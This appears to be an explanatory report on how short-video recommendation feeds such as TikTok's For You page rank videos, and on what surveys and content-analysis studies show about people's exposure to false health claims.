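# Short-video recommendation feeds and exposure to health misinformation

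## What it would mean for a feed to steer people to false health claims

A For You feed is an endless stream of short videos that an app's software selects for each user, mostly from accounts the user does not follow. The name comes from TikTok's For You page, and Instagram's Reels tab and YouTube Shorts have similar streams. Some of the videos give false health advice. It is hard to say whether the software leads people to that advice, mostly because "leads people to" can mean several different things.

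### The feed, followed accounts and search

The feed is run by a recommender system, software that predicts how a user will respond to each available video and orders the feed by those predictions. It learns from deliberate acts, such as liking a video, and from viewing behaviour, such as watching or skipping one. TikTok says its system scores each video by how likely the user is to interact with it and puts the highest-scoring videos in the feed.

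Hootsuite, a company that sells social media tools, lists four places to find videos on TikTok: the For You feed, a feed of followed accounts, a Discover page of rising content, and the search bar. Users choose which accounts to follow and what to search for, but they influence the For You feed only indirectly, through past behaviour. Someone who sees a false cancer cure after typing "cancer cure" was looking for videos on that subject, while someone who sees the same video between two cooking clips in the For You feed was shown it without asking.

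The separation is not complete. TikTok (2023) says that following new accounts and exploring hashtags also change what the For You feed shows later. Still, the feed and the search bar lead to different videos. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared the two using accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. The median video in the feed typically had around ten times as many plays as the median search result. They attribute this to the feed favouring videos that hold a mass audience, while search returns obscure ones that match the query. A study of search results therefore can't replace a study of the feed.

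The feed matters more than the other routes because, by TikTok's account, it is where most users spend their time. The company also says that each person's feed is unique, which makes the feed hard to study. Any figure for what "the feed" shows applies only to a particular account, with a particular history, over particular days.

### How many people get health information this way

The best recent figures come from two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which each covered about 5,000 adults, in June and October 2025. Stocking, Widjaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Why do Americans get information from health and wellness influencers* that 40% of US adults ever get health and wellness information from social media influencers or podcasts. Of these, 67% say they mostly happen to come across it, and 33% say they are mostly looking for it. This means that roughly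 27% of all US adults (67% of 40%) get such information mostly by accident.

Younger people are more likely to get health information from influencers or podcasts. Half of U.S. adults under 50 do so, according to Pew data reported in *Half of U.S. adults under 50 get health information from influencers* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The polling firm SSRS puts the share at 57% among women aged 18 to 29, ten percentage points higher than among men of the same age.

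Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* that health care providers are still the most common source of health information, and the one people regard as most accurate. In Pew's October survey, 85% of adults reported getting health information from providers at least sometimes, compared with 36% from social media and 22% from AI chatbots (Salud America!, *Where Do Americans Get Their Health Information?*).

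The two-thirds figure is the one relevant to feeds, but Pew asked about all platforms together. "Happen to come across" describes a For You feed very well, but it also describes a clip that a cousin sent, a post from an account the person followed years ago for recipes, or a podcast guest who brought up supplements. The question also didn't cover accuracy. Pew separately asked how much people trust influencers' health information and how far it differs from what health care providers say. Among those who use it, 18% said it was "extremely" or "very" different, and 38% said it was not too different or not at all different. These answers reflect impressions rather than checks of the claims, and a person who has absorbed a false claim may well not notice anything wrong. The survey does show that unsought health information reaches a lot of people, so it is worth knowing how much of it is wrong.

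### What counts as health misinformation

Health misinformation is a health claim that is false, misleading or unsupported by the best available evidence, whatever the speaker's intent. This is close to the definition in the U.S. Surgeon General's *Confronting Health Misinformation* (2021), which judges claims by "the best available evidence at the time". The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) similarly defines misinformation as information that asserts or implies claims inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time.

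The committee left out intent because it is a property of the person sharing a video rather than of the claim, and researchers can rarely find out what that person believed. It left out harm partly because it is still an open question how much harm misinformation does, and it would be odd for a definition to settle that. The word "implies" covers true statements that suggest something false. The committee's example is a *Washington Post* headline correctly reporting that vaccinated people made up a majority of COVID deaths. Most of the people at greatest risk had been vaccinated by then, so the headline was not evidence that vaccines had failed, but opponents of vaccination shared it as if it were.

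The phrase "at the time" matters too. Early in the pandemic, doctors did not know whether the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine helped against COVID-19. Within months, trials had made it fairly clear that it did not. A hopeful video about the drug from the first weeks should be judged differently from an identical video made a year later, so a researcher rating old videos has to decide which date's evidence to use. On some questions, such as when to begin breast cancer screening, the evidence supports more than one answer. The rating then depends on who makes it, and the question of who should decide is more contentious when law is involved.

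Three other kinds of content often end up in the same counts as health misinformation.

Health advice can be accurate but still low in quality. In *Quality and accuracy of complementary feeding information on Instagram*, Rafter, Proctor and colleagues (2026) rated 302 Instagram posts about starting babies on solid food. Of the 103 posts that named a starting age, 93.2% gave the six months that the World Health Organization recommends. Yet 93.0% of all the posts scored as "mediocre" on a quality scale, because they cited no sources, skipped the risks or pointed to no further help. The accuracy scores also need careful reading. The team marked 89.2% of the posts about food types as inaccurate on sugar because they did not mention avoiding sugary foods, not because they recommended them. The study left out video posts, so its numbers illustrate the measurement problem but are not evidence about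 feeds. Deakin University's *Bad influence* (2024) describes a similar gap in nearly 700 nutrition posts from large Instagram accounts, where 45% contained inaccurate information but nine in ten were of low quality. Quoting the larger figure as the rate of falsehood would double the share of posts found to be inaccurate.

True but distressing content is distinct from health misinformation. A woman who films herself during a panic attack, or describes her miscarriage accurately, has made no false claim. The video might be bad for some viewers at some moments and useful to others.

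Some content is harmful without making a claim about health. A video that glamorises self-harm, for example, may assert nothing that a fact-checker could test. Other content is both dangerous and false, such as a clip recommending a ten-day water fast to "flush out" kidney disease. Studies therefore need to count harmful content and false claims separately.

Studies of feeds often don't separate false health claims from other harmful content. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tracked "potentially harmful" mental health videos on TikTok. Their label covers suicide and self-harm, "toxic positivity" (relentless cheerfulness that dismisses real distress), self-diagnosis and misinformation. Toxic positivity and self-diagnosis made up the largest shares. Saffari and Pierri used 13 categories of harm drawn from TikTok's rules. Only one includes misinformation,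 and only when it could cause significant harm. That category also covers fake engagement and deceptively edited video. Their highest estimate for ordinary scrolling was that 48.6% of videos shown to accounts registered as 19-year-olds in Italy were harmful. Most of those videos contained sexually suggestive content, nudity or other material that TikTok restricts to adults, so the figure isn't evidence about false cures.

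Researchers who study misinformation disagree about what it is. The National Academies committee cites a review that found 75 different definitions of misinformation and related terms in health research. Pope, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Health Misinformation*, cite an estimate that as many as 85% of research papers don't specify which definition they used. In the 60 papers they analysed, the term had been applied to personal stories, incomplete advice and opinions that no evidence could refute, such as a parent's view that a vaccine was "not needed". *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia* (2026), a systematic review, accepted each study's judgment of what was false, which is a reasonable method but means that its combined findings include the same inconsistencies.

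### Four claims that need different evidence

The worry about feeds is older than most of the research on them. The Surgeon General warned in 2021 that a user who meets misinformation once could see more and more of it, because algorithms favour content similar to what the user has already seen. TikTok itself concedes that personalisation risks an increasingly uniform stream, though a uniform stream of dog videos would also fit that description. Behind the general worry are at least four separate claims:

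1. False health videos are common on the platform.
2. The feed shows people more of them than some comparison would.
3. The feed concentrates them for people who show an interest in health.
4. The feed moves people from harmless interests to false claims.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Three terms and an example with made-up numbers help explain why.

Suppose a researcher opens an account, watches home-workout videos for a week, and then records the next 200 videos in its feed. Six contain a false health claim. A second account, with no viewing history, gets 2 such videos in 200 over the same days. The *exposure rate* is the share of videos shown to an account that have a given property, so here it is 3% for the workout account and 1% for the new one. *Amplification* is an exposure rate higher than that of a stated comparison. The workout account's rate is three times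 the new account's, or two percentage points higher; both descriptions are correct, but they leave very different impressions. *Drift* is a change over time in what a feed shows, for example from fitness videos to false cures.

These figures don't show that false health videos are common on the platform. A feed is a selection of the platform's videos, so a 3% rate in the feed reveals little about the rate across the platform. To estimate that rate, researchers have to sample the platform's videos. Axios' *The online health misinformation machine* reports that University of Chicago researchers did something like this for sinusitis on TikTok and found false claims in 44% of the videos they examined. The rate across a platform also doesn't show how often a given person sees false claims. Someone whose feed never includes a sinusitis video has no exposure to false claims from that source, however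 bad the videos are.

The figures fit the claim that the feed shows more false videos than a comparison would, provided that the comparison is a new account. But a new account is not a neutral baseline. TikTok says it starts users who choose no interests on a general feed of popular videos, so the comparison is with whatever is popular. If the researcher had also scrolled through the latest posts from the accounts a typical workout fan follows, and found 8 false videos in 200, the same 6 videos would mean that the recommender system had reduced exposure relative to that baseline. The difference between the two accounts could also be due to chance. If both drew their videos at random from one pool, a split at least as lopsided as 6 and 2 would turn up more than a quarter of the time, so these eight videos can only illustrate the claim.

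To support the claim about people who show an interest in health, the researcher needs to know that the interest made the difference. If a third account, with a history of watching only football, also got 6 false videos in 200, then perhaps any history raises the rate. The total number of health videos each account saw also matters. Suppose the workout account saw 60 health videos, 6 of them false, and the new account saw 20, 2 of them false. One health video in ten was false in both feeds, so the workout account got more false videos only because it got more health videos overall. If instead both accounts saw 60 health videos, the false share was about 3% for the new account and 10% for the workout account, which suggests that the system favoured the false ones, or at least the kind of health video in which false claims are common. Both cases produce the same headline figures of 6 in 200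 and 2 in 200, but the first would call for better health videos across the board and the second for a change to the ranking.

Jamie and colleagues found that mental health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, compared with 11 to 13% for accounts that skipped them. But the potentially harmful share of those videos was roughly comparable in both groups.

The most serious of the four claims is that feeds move people from harmless interests to false claims. Totals cannot support it, because it is about the order in which videos appear. Six false videos spread evenly across the 200 would show no drift. If all six appeared in the second hundred, that would be consistent with drift, provided the new account's feed did not change in the same way over the same days, as it might if a false cure went viral that week. The account must also start from harmless interests.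 If the researcher set it up by watching miracle-cure videos, being shown more of them would not be evidence of drift.

Drift toward false videos doesn't by itself show whether the feed or the viewer caused it. Suppose the workout account came across one false video by chance, watched it to the end, and then got five more. The feed would be responding to the viewer's behavior at least as much as it was steering the viewer. The clearest evidence of steering would come from an account that treats true and false health videos alike, with the same watch time and no likes, and is still shown a growing share of false ones. Real people don't behave like that, so studies of them have to separate what the system offered from what they chose to watch.

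## How a short-video feed picks the next video

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has less than half a second to choose from billions of videos. The company's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports more than 400,000 requests for recommendations per second. No app can run its best model on every video for every user at that speed, so feeds usually choose in stages. Quick checks and rough matching first cut the library down to a shortlist. A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each video on the shortlist, a formula combines those predictions into one score per video, and a few final rules rearrange the top of the list.

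Companies differ in how much they disclose about their feeds. TikTok describes the stages but, as Social Media Today points out, not how much weight each factor gets. The "Why this video" tool that TikTok (2022) announced gives users general reasons for a recommendation, such as their own past interactions. X, formerly Twitter, has disclosed much more. PPC Land reports that it released the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks. X (2026) published an expanded version in May. X carries mostly written posts, but its feed does the same job as TikTok's, and the code shows details that TikTok keeps private. Instagram and YouTube run separate systems, so none of the weights below applies to Reels or Shorts.

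### Getting onto the shortlist

TikTok first moderates new uploads using software and human reviewers. It deletes videos that break its rules. Videos it considers unsuitable for a broad audience stay on the app but can't appear in the For You feed, and neither can anything posted by a user under 16.

The eligibility rules cover some health misinformation, so a false claim can make a video ineligible. But an eligible video may still be inaccurate. An otherwise acceptable video claiming that a herbal drink dissolves kidney stones overnight stays eligible unless a reviewer or classifier identifies the claim as false and harmful enough to act on. TikTok also restricts graphic medical procedures, so an accurate video of an operation may be ineligible.

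The system then retrieves a large number of eligible videos that might suit the user, based partly on what other people watched. In TikTok's example, if you and another user have both engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video that the other user engaged with. Suppose that many people who watched one video about migraine triggers and another about magnesium also watched a third that recommends ear piercing as a migraine cure. The system may well show the third video to someone who watches the first two, without anyone having to consider whether ear piercing cures migraines.

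X's code shows one way to do this at scale. A neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second network turns every post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, developer JOPR's walkthrough of a later release of the code, puts the shortlist at a few thousand posts, of which 50 survive scoring and 35 reach the user.

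A video that misses the shortlist can't appear in the feed, however well it would have scored. So a feed may contain few accurate videos about migraines because the app has few of them or because retrieval left them off the shortlist, rather than because of the ranking formula.

### Signals and predictions

Deliberate acts such as a like, a follow or a tap on "Not interested" are explicit signals. Viewing behaviour is an implicit signal, because the system has to infer interest from it. TikTok counts finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest, and being in the same country as the creator as a weak one. Netsafe's *Control your scroll on TikTok*, a guide from New Zealand, also lists the topics a person has searched for, so searching for a worrying symptom can affect the feed as well as the search results. These are descriptions of the system, and researchers have to use test accounts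 to measure how strongly each signal affects a feed in practice.

Implicit signals are far more plentiful than explicit ones, because every video produces a watch time and very few produce a like. Kuaishou reported that, for the videos one version of its model recommended, the average predicted chance was 89% for a view, 4.4% for a like and 2.2% for a follow.

Signals such as watch time are also harder to interpret. A nurse who watches a video promoting a false cancer cure to the end because it appals her produces the same watch time as a frightened patient who believes it. The nurse can tap "Not interested", but she has to think of it and bother to do it. In *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues set out to measure how much influence such controls give users.

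Kuaishou's model uses the user's 20 most recent interactions, 256 that showed strong interest, and a compressed version of a history of up to 100,000 videos, as well as details such as age and gender. For each video, the record includes its length, how long the user watched, and whether they liked, disliked, shared or commented on it.

The system uses records like these to estimate how the user would respond to each video on the shortlist. TikTok's published list of predictions includes the chance that the user will like the video, share it, comment on it, follow its author, tap its soundtrack, mark it "Not interested", finish it or skip it, as well as how long they will watch. The list, which TikTok says is not exhaustive, covers only what the viewer does and includes no estimate of whether the video is true.

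### From predictions to one score

The best-known formula for combining the predictions comes from an internal document headed "TikTok Algo 101". The New York Times columnist Ben Smith described it in December 2021. According to Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, the document gave the system four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote it for nontechnical employees, and a company spokeswoman confirmed that it was genuine. It was less of a secret than it seemed: Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times* noted that it had been circulating publicly for a year under another name. Gizmodo Australia reproduced the formula, which in slightly tidier notation is:

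score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The press accounts did not define the letters. P is probably a predicted probability, E is probably the expected viewing time, and V is probably the value the company places on each response.

The formula is now out of date, and it was a simplification even at the time. The engineers warned, in a passage that We Got This Covered quotes, that the equation in use was much more complicated but followed the same logic. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the Times, called the design "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". In his remarks, which FlowingData (2021) reprinted, he attributed TikTok's advantage to enormous amounts of data and very engaged users.

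TikTok still says that it combines predictions for each kind of interaction into an overall score. X's formula does this by multiplying each predicted probability by a weight and adding up the results, with negative weights for responses such as blocking the author or reporting the post. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the later release and gives some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and minus 234 for a report. The weights apply to the chance that this viewer will do something, not to a tally of what others have done, so people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would make no difference to the ranking.

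For example, a user's shortlist might contain two videos about kidney stones. In one, a urologist says in the first few seconds that drinking more water helps prevent stones, and then explains why. In the other, a man promises a drink that dissolves any stone overnight, but names the ingredients only at the end. The system predicts the same response to both videos except for watch time. The numbers in the table are all invented.

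| Response | Value | Accurate explanation | False cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10 | 5% chance: 0.5 points | 5% chance: 0.5 points |
| Comment | 20 | 1% chance: 0.2 points | 1% chance: 0.2 points |
| Watch time | 0.1 per second | 18 seconds: 1.8 points | 30 seconds: 3.0 points |
| Play | 1 | 80% chance: 0.8 points | 80% chance: 0.8 points |
| **Score** | | **3.3** | **4.5** |

The false cure ranks first because the man kept people watching by holding back the recipe. If the urologist had kept them watching longer, the same formula would have ranked her video first. Nothing in the formula favours falsehood as such, so it matters a great deal whether false health videos hold attention better, which can't be determined from the formula.

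Accuracy could still affect in several ways which video the feed picks. The simplest is moderation, where a reviewer makes the false-cure video ineligible so that the feed can't pick it, whatever its score.

The company could also demote the false cure by multiplying its score by a factor below one. With a factor of 0.7, the score drops to 3.15 and the video falls behind the urologist's. With 0.8, it drops only to 3.6 and the video stays ahead, so a mild demotion might change nothing for this user. Kuaishou has used a multiplier of this kind against "viral content farms", accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos. Its engineers noticed that their new system showed many more of these videos when they ran it without filters. They set a target share for such videos and scaled down the reward for them whenever the share went above it. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch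 time and time in the app held steady. Recycled clips are presumably much easier to identify than false medical claims, but a company that could reliably label false claims could use the same method to demote them.

Viewers can also affect the ranking indirectly, through the reports they are predicted to make. If the system predicts a 0.2% chance that this user will report the false cure, and a report has an invented value of minus 200, the false cure loses 0.4 points but still scores higher, 4.1 to 3.3. Because the prediction is specific to each viewer, the penalty is largest for someone who would recognise the drink as nonsense. The predicted chance of a report is close to zero for someone inclined to believe in the drink, so the penalty would do little to protect them.

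### Variety, new users and new videos

After scoring videos, platforms adjust which ones appear in the feed. TikTok generally avoids playing two videos in a row with the same sound or from the same creator, and it leaves out videos the user has already seen. If several top-ranked videos are too similar, it replaces some of them. X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author. According to JOPR, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.

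How much these rules help depends on what counts as similar. A rule against repeating sounds or creators would still allow ten videos that make the same false claim about sunscreen, if each had a different creator and a different song. TikTok says its check is also meant to reduce repetitive themes, but its only example of excessive similarity is a shared sound.

The system also has to balance exploitation, which means showing what already works for a user, with exploration, which means showing unfamiliar videos to learn more about that user's tastes. With exploitation alone, the system would never detect that a football fan also likes pottery. The 2021 document warned that a user who kept getting one kind of video would soon get bored and close the app, and The Verge Today (2021) reports that the suggested remedy was a "forced recommendation" of something new. TikTok has said publicly that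 it sometimes shows videos that don't match a user's interests or that have few likes, partly to learn what appeals to a wider audience.

Exploration can either reduce or increase exposure to health misinformation. It can interrupt a run of false cures with a cooking video, but it can also recommend a false cure to someone who has never shown any interest in health. If that person stops to watch, the system can use that signal to recommend similar videos.

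A new user has no history, so almost everything the feed shows is exploration. The system has only the account's region, language and device, plus any categories of interest the user picks at the start. The user's first likes, comments and replays then start the personalisation. Because the system has so little other data, each early reaction probably counts for more than it would in a five-year-old account, so research findings from newly opened accounts may not apply to older ones.

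When a video is new, the system may know a lot about the viewers but has no reactions to the video. It can use the caption, hashtags, sound, length and region. TikTok says that an account's follower count and past successes are not direct factors, though accounts with many followers tend to get more views. An unknown account can therefore reach a large audience with its first video, whether it belongs to someone selling a false cure or a pharmacist correcting it. In the release that JOPR examined, X's system goes further and can lift one post with under 1,000 impressions, from an author with under 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed.

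Kuaishou's newer system converts each video into three codes, from coarse to fine, based on its caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames. Videos with similar content get similar codes, so the system can apply what it has learned about old videos to new ones. The engineers also train it to place videos close together when the same people click on them. A new video promoting a "parasite cleanse" would probably be placed near older parasite-cleanse videos and shown first to people who liked those. A doctor's rebuttal might be placed near the same videos or elsewhere, depending on its wording and on who watches it.

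### Learning from the reaction

After the user watches or skips the video, the system adds that reaction to the user's history, which the model uses to make its next predictions. The system can also use the reaction as a new training example to update the model itself.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the second process from ByteDance, TikTok's original owner. The system it describes keeps training while it runs, whereas many others stay unchanged between rounds of training on stored data. One queue records what users do, and another records the data the system had about the user and the item when it made the recommendation. A program matches records from the two queues to produce training examples, which the training computers use to adjust the model. Every minute or so, these computers send the updated numbers that represent individual users and items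 to the computers that serve recommendations. The rest of the model changes more slowly, so the engineers update it once a day, at a quiet time such as midnight.

The model is updated quickly because someone's interests can change from one minute to the next. Liu and colleagues tested the benefit on a public set of advertising data. They measured how often the model ranks a randomly chosen ad that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked. The result was about 79.4% without continuous training, 79.66% with updates every five hours and 79.80% with updates every half hour. In a live test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, the gain was much bigger, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days. Both tests used ads, and the engineers name a commercial product called BytePlus Recommend as a user of Monolith but don't say that Monolith runs TikTok's feed.

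Monolith also ignores items that have appeared only a few times, because it can't learn much from so few examples. A system like this therefore has to rely on general features of a new video, such as hashtags, until enough people have seen it. After that, it can learn that the video holds attention faster than a person can check a claim about kidney disease against the medical evidence.

### A feedback loop in numbers

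The reaction to one batch of videos affects the choice of the next, so a small difference in watch time can grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of a feed is about gut health, and that the user watches each gut-health video for 32 seconds and every other video for 7. Suppose also that the system sets the topic's next share of the feed equal to its share of the user's watch time.

In the first 100 videos, the 5 about gut health get 160 seconds of viewing and the other 95 get 665. Gut health therefore has about 19% of the viewing time, and its share of the feed rises to match. Its share then rises to 52% in the next round and 83% in the one after. The ratio of gut-health videos to other videos grows by a factor of 32/7, or about 4.6, in each round, because gut-health videos average 32 seconds of viewing and the others average 7. Smaller differences compound more slowly. At 10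 seconds against 7, the topic takes nine rounds to pass half of the feed.

The user's tastes don't change in this example. They watched gut-health videos for 32 seconds at both the start and the end. A constant preference is enough to produce the whole change in the feed, though someone looking only at the feed might conclude that the user had become obsessed with gut health.

In real systems, several things slow or limit a topic's growth. One is exploration, where the system fills some slots without regard to watch time. If it fills a fifth of the slots this way, and 5% of those go to gut health, the topic levels off at about 76% of the feed. If it fills half the slots this way, the topic levels off at about 40%. Diversity rules can lower the share further. The supply of good videos on one topic is also limited, particularly if the app won't repeat any. People get bored too, and once the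 user watches the twentieth video about probiotics for only 7 seconds, the topic stops growing. A long viewing history also slows the growth, since one evening of gut-health videos is a small part of a record of 100,000 videos.

A real feed could become dominated by one topic faster than the model's feed does, though. The model assigns slots in proportion to watch time, while real systems pick the videos with the highest scores. If every gut-health video on the shortlist outscored everything else, a system without safeguards against this could fill the feed with them in a single round.

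The arithmetic shows that such a loop is possible, but not how strong it is on any real app. The model produces growth because its rule for setting the next share guarantees it. The 45% that Jamie and colleagues found for accounts lingering on mental health videos is well below what the model reaches in its third round. The example is also about a topic rather than false claims. For the loop to favor false gut health videos over accurate ones, the user would have to watch the false ones for longer, and the system would have to detect something that separates the two, such as a hashtag, a creator or a shared audience.

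### What has changed since 2021

The biggest technical change is that some companies have begun to replace the stages with a single model. Kuaishou's version, *OneRec*, predicts the three codes of the next video from the videos the user has watched, in roughly the way a chatbot's model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. In the original paper, *OneRec* (2025), the model produced a whole session of videos at once, based on videos the user had properly watched, liked or shared, or that had led them to follow someone. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) treats OneRec as a leading example of the approach and reports that its running costs are 10.6% of the staged design's. By the time of the technical report, OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's two main apps. Judging by its title, *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) describes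 related work by ByteDance for advertising on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok.

OneRec first learns to predict what people watched in feeds the older system chose. This training alone would carry over any biases the older system had, so the engineers add a second kind, in which the model proposes videos and another network grades them. The grading network learns from clicks, likes, watch time and other responses how much each should count for each user, replacing the fixed weights in the older formulas.

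The choice of reward affects viewing. In one set of tests, the engineers rewarded the model only for the predicted chance of a view, a stand-in for watch time. In one configuration, total watch time rose by 5.2% compared with the older system, but people watched 15% fewer videos, so they spent about 24% more time on each. Most of that shift was already there without the reward training. The engineers also caution that longer watching doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations. When they switched to the broader grade, watch time and the number of videos viewed both rose slightly.

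None of this takes accuracy into account. The grade still comes from viewers' responses, and the engineers call their reward design "very rudimentary". The content-farm episode also suggests that a new model can unintentionally change how much of some kind of content people see, so an audit done before a switch may not describe the feed after it.

TikTok's US feed has changed for political reasons. US officials had long worried that the Chinese government could use the recommender system to influence what Americans see. Under the plan Fortune (2025) described in September, the US software company Oracle would receive a copy of the algorithm, inspect it and have it retrained on US data. It was unclear at the time whether this would amount to a separate American TikTok. In January 2026 ByteDance announced a joint venture with non-Chinese investors. Fortune (2026) reports that the venture hosts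 US user data on Oracle's servers, reviews the app's code, retrains the recommender system and sets content moderation policies for US users. According to the announcement on the website of Silver Lake, an investor, the venture will keep testing and updating the system on US data.

"Retrain" could mean a large or a small change to the system. Training the same model only on American viewing would change its predictions, since Americans and Indonesians watch different things. But it wouldn't necessarily change the weight given to watch time. In a formula like the one from 2021, the company sets the weights and could leave them unchanged. In a letter published by his office, Senator Markey complained that the venture hadn't explained whether the retraining would cover the whole system or only parts of it, whether it would use behavioural data, or when it would happen.

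By July 2026 the US Department of Justice (2026) had stated in a legal opinion that the venture "has revised" the algorithm and operates independently of ByteDance. The opinion addressed whether federal employees may use TikTok on government devices. It concerned data security and ownership, so the department had no reason to consider health content. Some of the opinion is also in dispute. The investors suing in *Tan v. Trump* allege in their Motion to Amend (2026) that the deal let ByteDance and the American unit keep a deep "operational relationship".

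The date and country of a TikTok audit now matter more than they used to. The venture controls both the moderation rules that decide which videos are eligible in the United States and the model that ranks them. A result from an American account in 2024 may therefore not hold for one today, and a result from a Swedish account may never have applied to American accounts.

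## How much health content is false, and whether false videos get more engagement

A recommender system can only choose from the videos people have posted, so it matters how many of those are false. Researchers estimate this through content analysis, in which they collect videos through hashtags, searches or a list of creators, and reviewers rate each one against medical evidence. Published estimates of the false share of health content range from a few percent to more than 80%, largely because researchers choose different videos and use different standards for what counts as false.

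### How researchers collect and rate the videos

Vu, Garcia-Rogers and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical procedure in *Gut Health Claims and Monetization Features on TikTok*. They opened a new account, so that past viewing would have less effect on the results, and searched TikTok for "guthealth", "gutcleansing" and "digestion". They scrolled until the app returned nothing more, and kept the first video they found from each of 412 creators. They were left with 174 videos after dropping organisations, accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, videos they could no longer find, and creators whose profession was unknown or unrelated.

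Four reviewers rated the health claims. They called a claim "poor" if it was unsupported, overstated or contrary to accepted guidelines, "moderate" if it was plausible but exaggerated or lacking context, and "high" if the evidence supported it and the creator presented it responsibly. They rated 53% of the videos poor, 29% moderate and 12% high. The other 6% made no health claim.

All four reviewers rated the same tenth of the sample to test whether they agreed. Their agreement was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Only one reviewer rated each of the remaining videos, so another reviewer might have put quite a few of them in a different category. The share of bad videos is 53% if only poor claims count and 82% if moderate ones count too, so the line between poor and moderate matters a lot.

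### How the definition changes the answer

Nutrition posts show the same problem more starkly. Zeng, Grgurevic and colleagues (2025), in *#WhatIEatinaDay*, rated 250 TikTok posts against dietary guidelines and other evidence. They found 14% completely accurate, 29% mostly accurate, 18% mostly inaccurate and 19% completely inaccurate. They couldn't assess the other 20%, such as recipes with no advice attached. (The percentages in their abstract are different, but the post counts in their results fit these.) From those ratings, one can calculate six different rates of misinformation:

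| What counts as misinformation | Share of all posts | Share of posts they could assess |
|---|---|---|
| Completely inaccurate | 19% | 24% |
| Mostly or completely inaccurate | 37% | 46% |
| Anything short of completely accurate | 66% | 83% |

Commonly quoted estimates of the share of health content on social media that is false range from 20% to 87%. Estimates for these same 250 posts span nearly that whole range.

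Reviews pool studies that differ in topic, platform and date. *Infodemics and health misinformation*, a review of earlier reviews, cites one that found misinformation in 0.2% to 28.8% of posts and another that found it in 20% to 30% of YouTube videos about emerging infectious diseases. *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social Media* (Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, 2021) covered only articles published before March 2019, so it excludes most research on TikTok.

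The highest recent figure for nutrition comes from Shine and Minehan (2026), in *Nutrition in the Influencer Era*. They collected 37,364 nutrition posts that 100 popular influencers had put on Instagram and TikTok between March 2024 and March 2025, and classified 78.5% of a random sample of 1,000 as misinformation. Only 24 of the influencers had verifiable nutrition qualifications. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad*, quotes one of the study's posts, which promoted apricot seeds as a cancer cure even though they can cause cyanide poisoning. But one of the five themes that Shine and Minehan identified in the misinformation was "insufficient information", which suggests that a post could count as misinformation partly because of what it left out.

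The random draw makes 78.5% a good estimate for those 100 influencers, with those who post most often counting for most, but not for nutrition posts in general. It also doesn't show that accuracy has got worse since an earlier Deakin University study, Denniss, Lindberg and colleagues' *#Fail* (2024), which found inaccuracies in 45% of posts from large Instagram accounts. *#Fail* used posts from 2020 and 2021 by Australian accounts, so the platforms, accounts and countries differ as well as the years.

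Checking videos against the medical literature can also produce odd results, though it sounds like a stricter test. Haß and Seifert (2025), in *Pharmacological topics of interest for young people*, did this for 121 of the most-liked TikTok videos about contraception, hormones and recreational drugs, and found misinformation in 32%. The claims they marked as incorrect include that emergency contraception raises breast cancer risk by 44% and that a copper IUD inflames the whole body. They also marked as incorrect a doctor's warning that alcohol with benzodiazepines is one of the most dangerous drug combinations, because many other combinations can be fatal. Both the IUD video and the doctor's video count equally toward the 32%, although believing the doctor would make a viewer safer and believing the IUD claim might lead a viewer to give up a reliable contraceptive.

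### How the choice of videos changes the answer

Studies of sunscreen videos show most clearly how the choice of sample can determine the result. In *Sunscreen is overwhelmingly promoted on TikTok*, Marcon, Zenone and colleagues (2026) took the most-viewed videos under five general hashtags, such as #sunscreen and #spf, and kept only one per account. Of 971 videos, 86.8% promoted sunscreen. Only 58, or 6.0%, raised health concerns about it, and 42 of those also promoted it. By contrast, *Perception, Quality, and Accuracy of Sunscreen Content on TikTok* cites a figure of 69% from Kearney and colleagues, who looked at videos about sunscreen conspiracy theories. Both figures could be right, because a search for conspiracy theories will find them even if they are rare among popular sunscreen videos.

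The share of misleading videos also differs by topic. In *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Content on TikTok*, Rohl, Jones and colleagues (2025) rated 12 of 100 popular #PTSD videos as misleading, 29 as useful and 59 as personal experience. They cite an earlier study that rated 52% of popular ADHD videos as misleading. Some of the gap may reflect how reviewers handle personal stories and jokes. For example, Rohl and colleagues rated as misleading a compilation of video game noises captioned as sounds that would give gamers PTSD.

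### Whether false videos get more engagement

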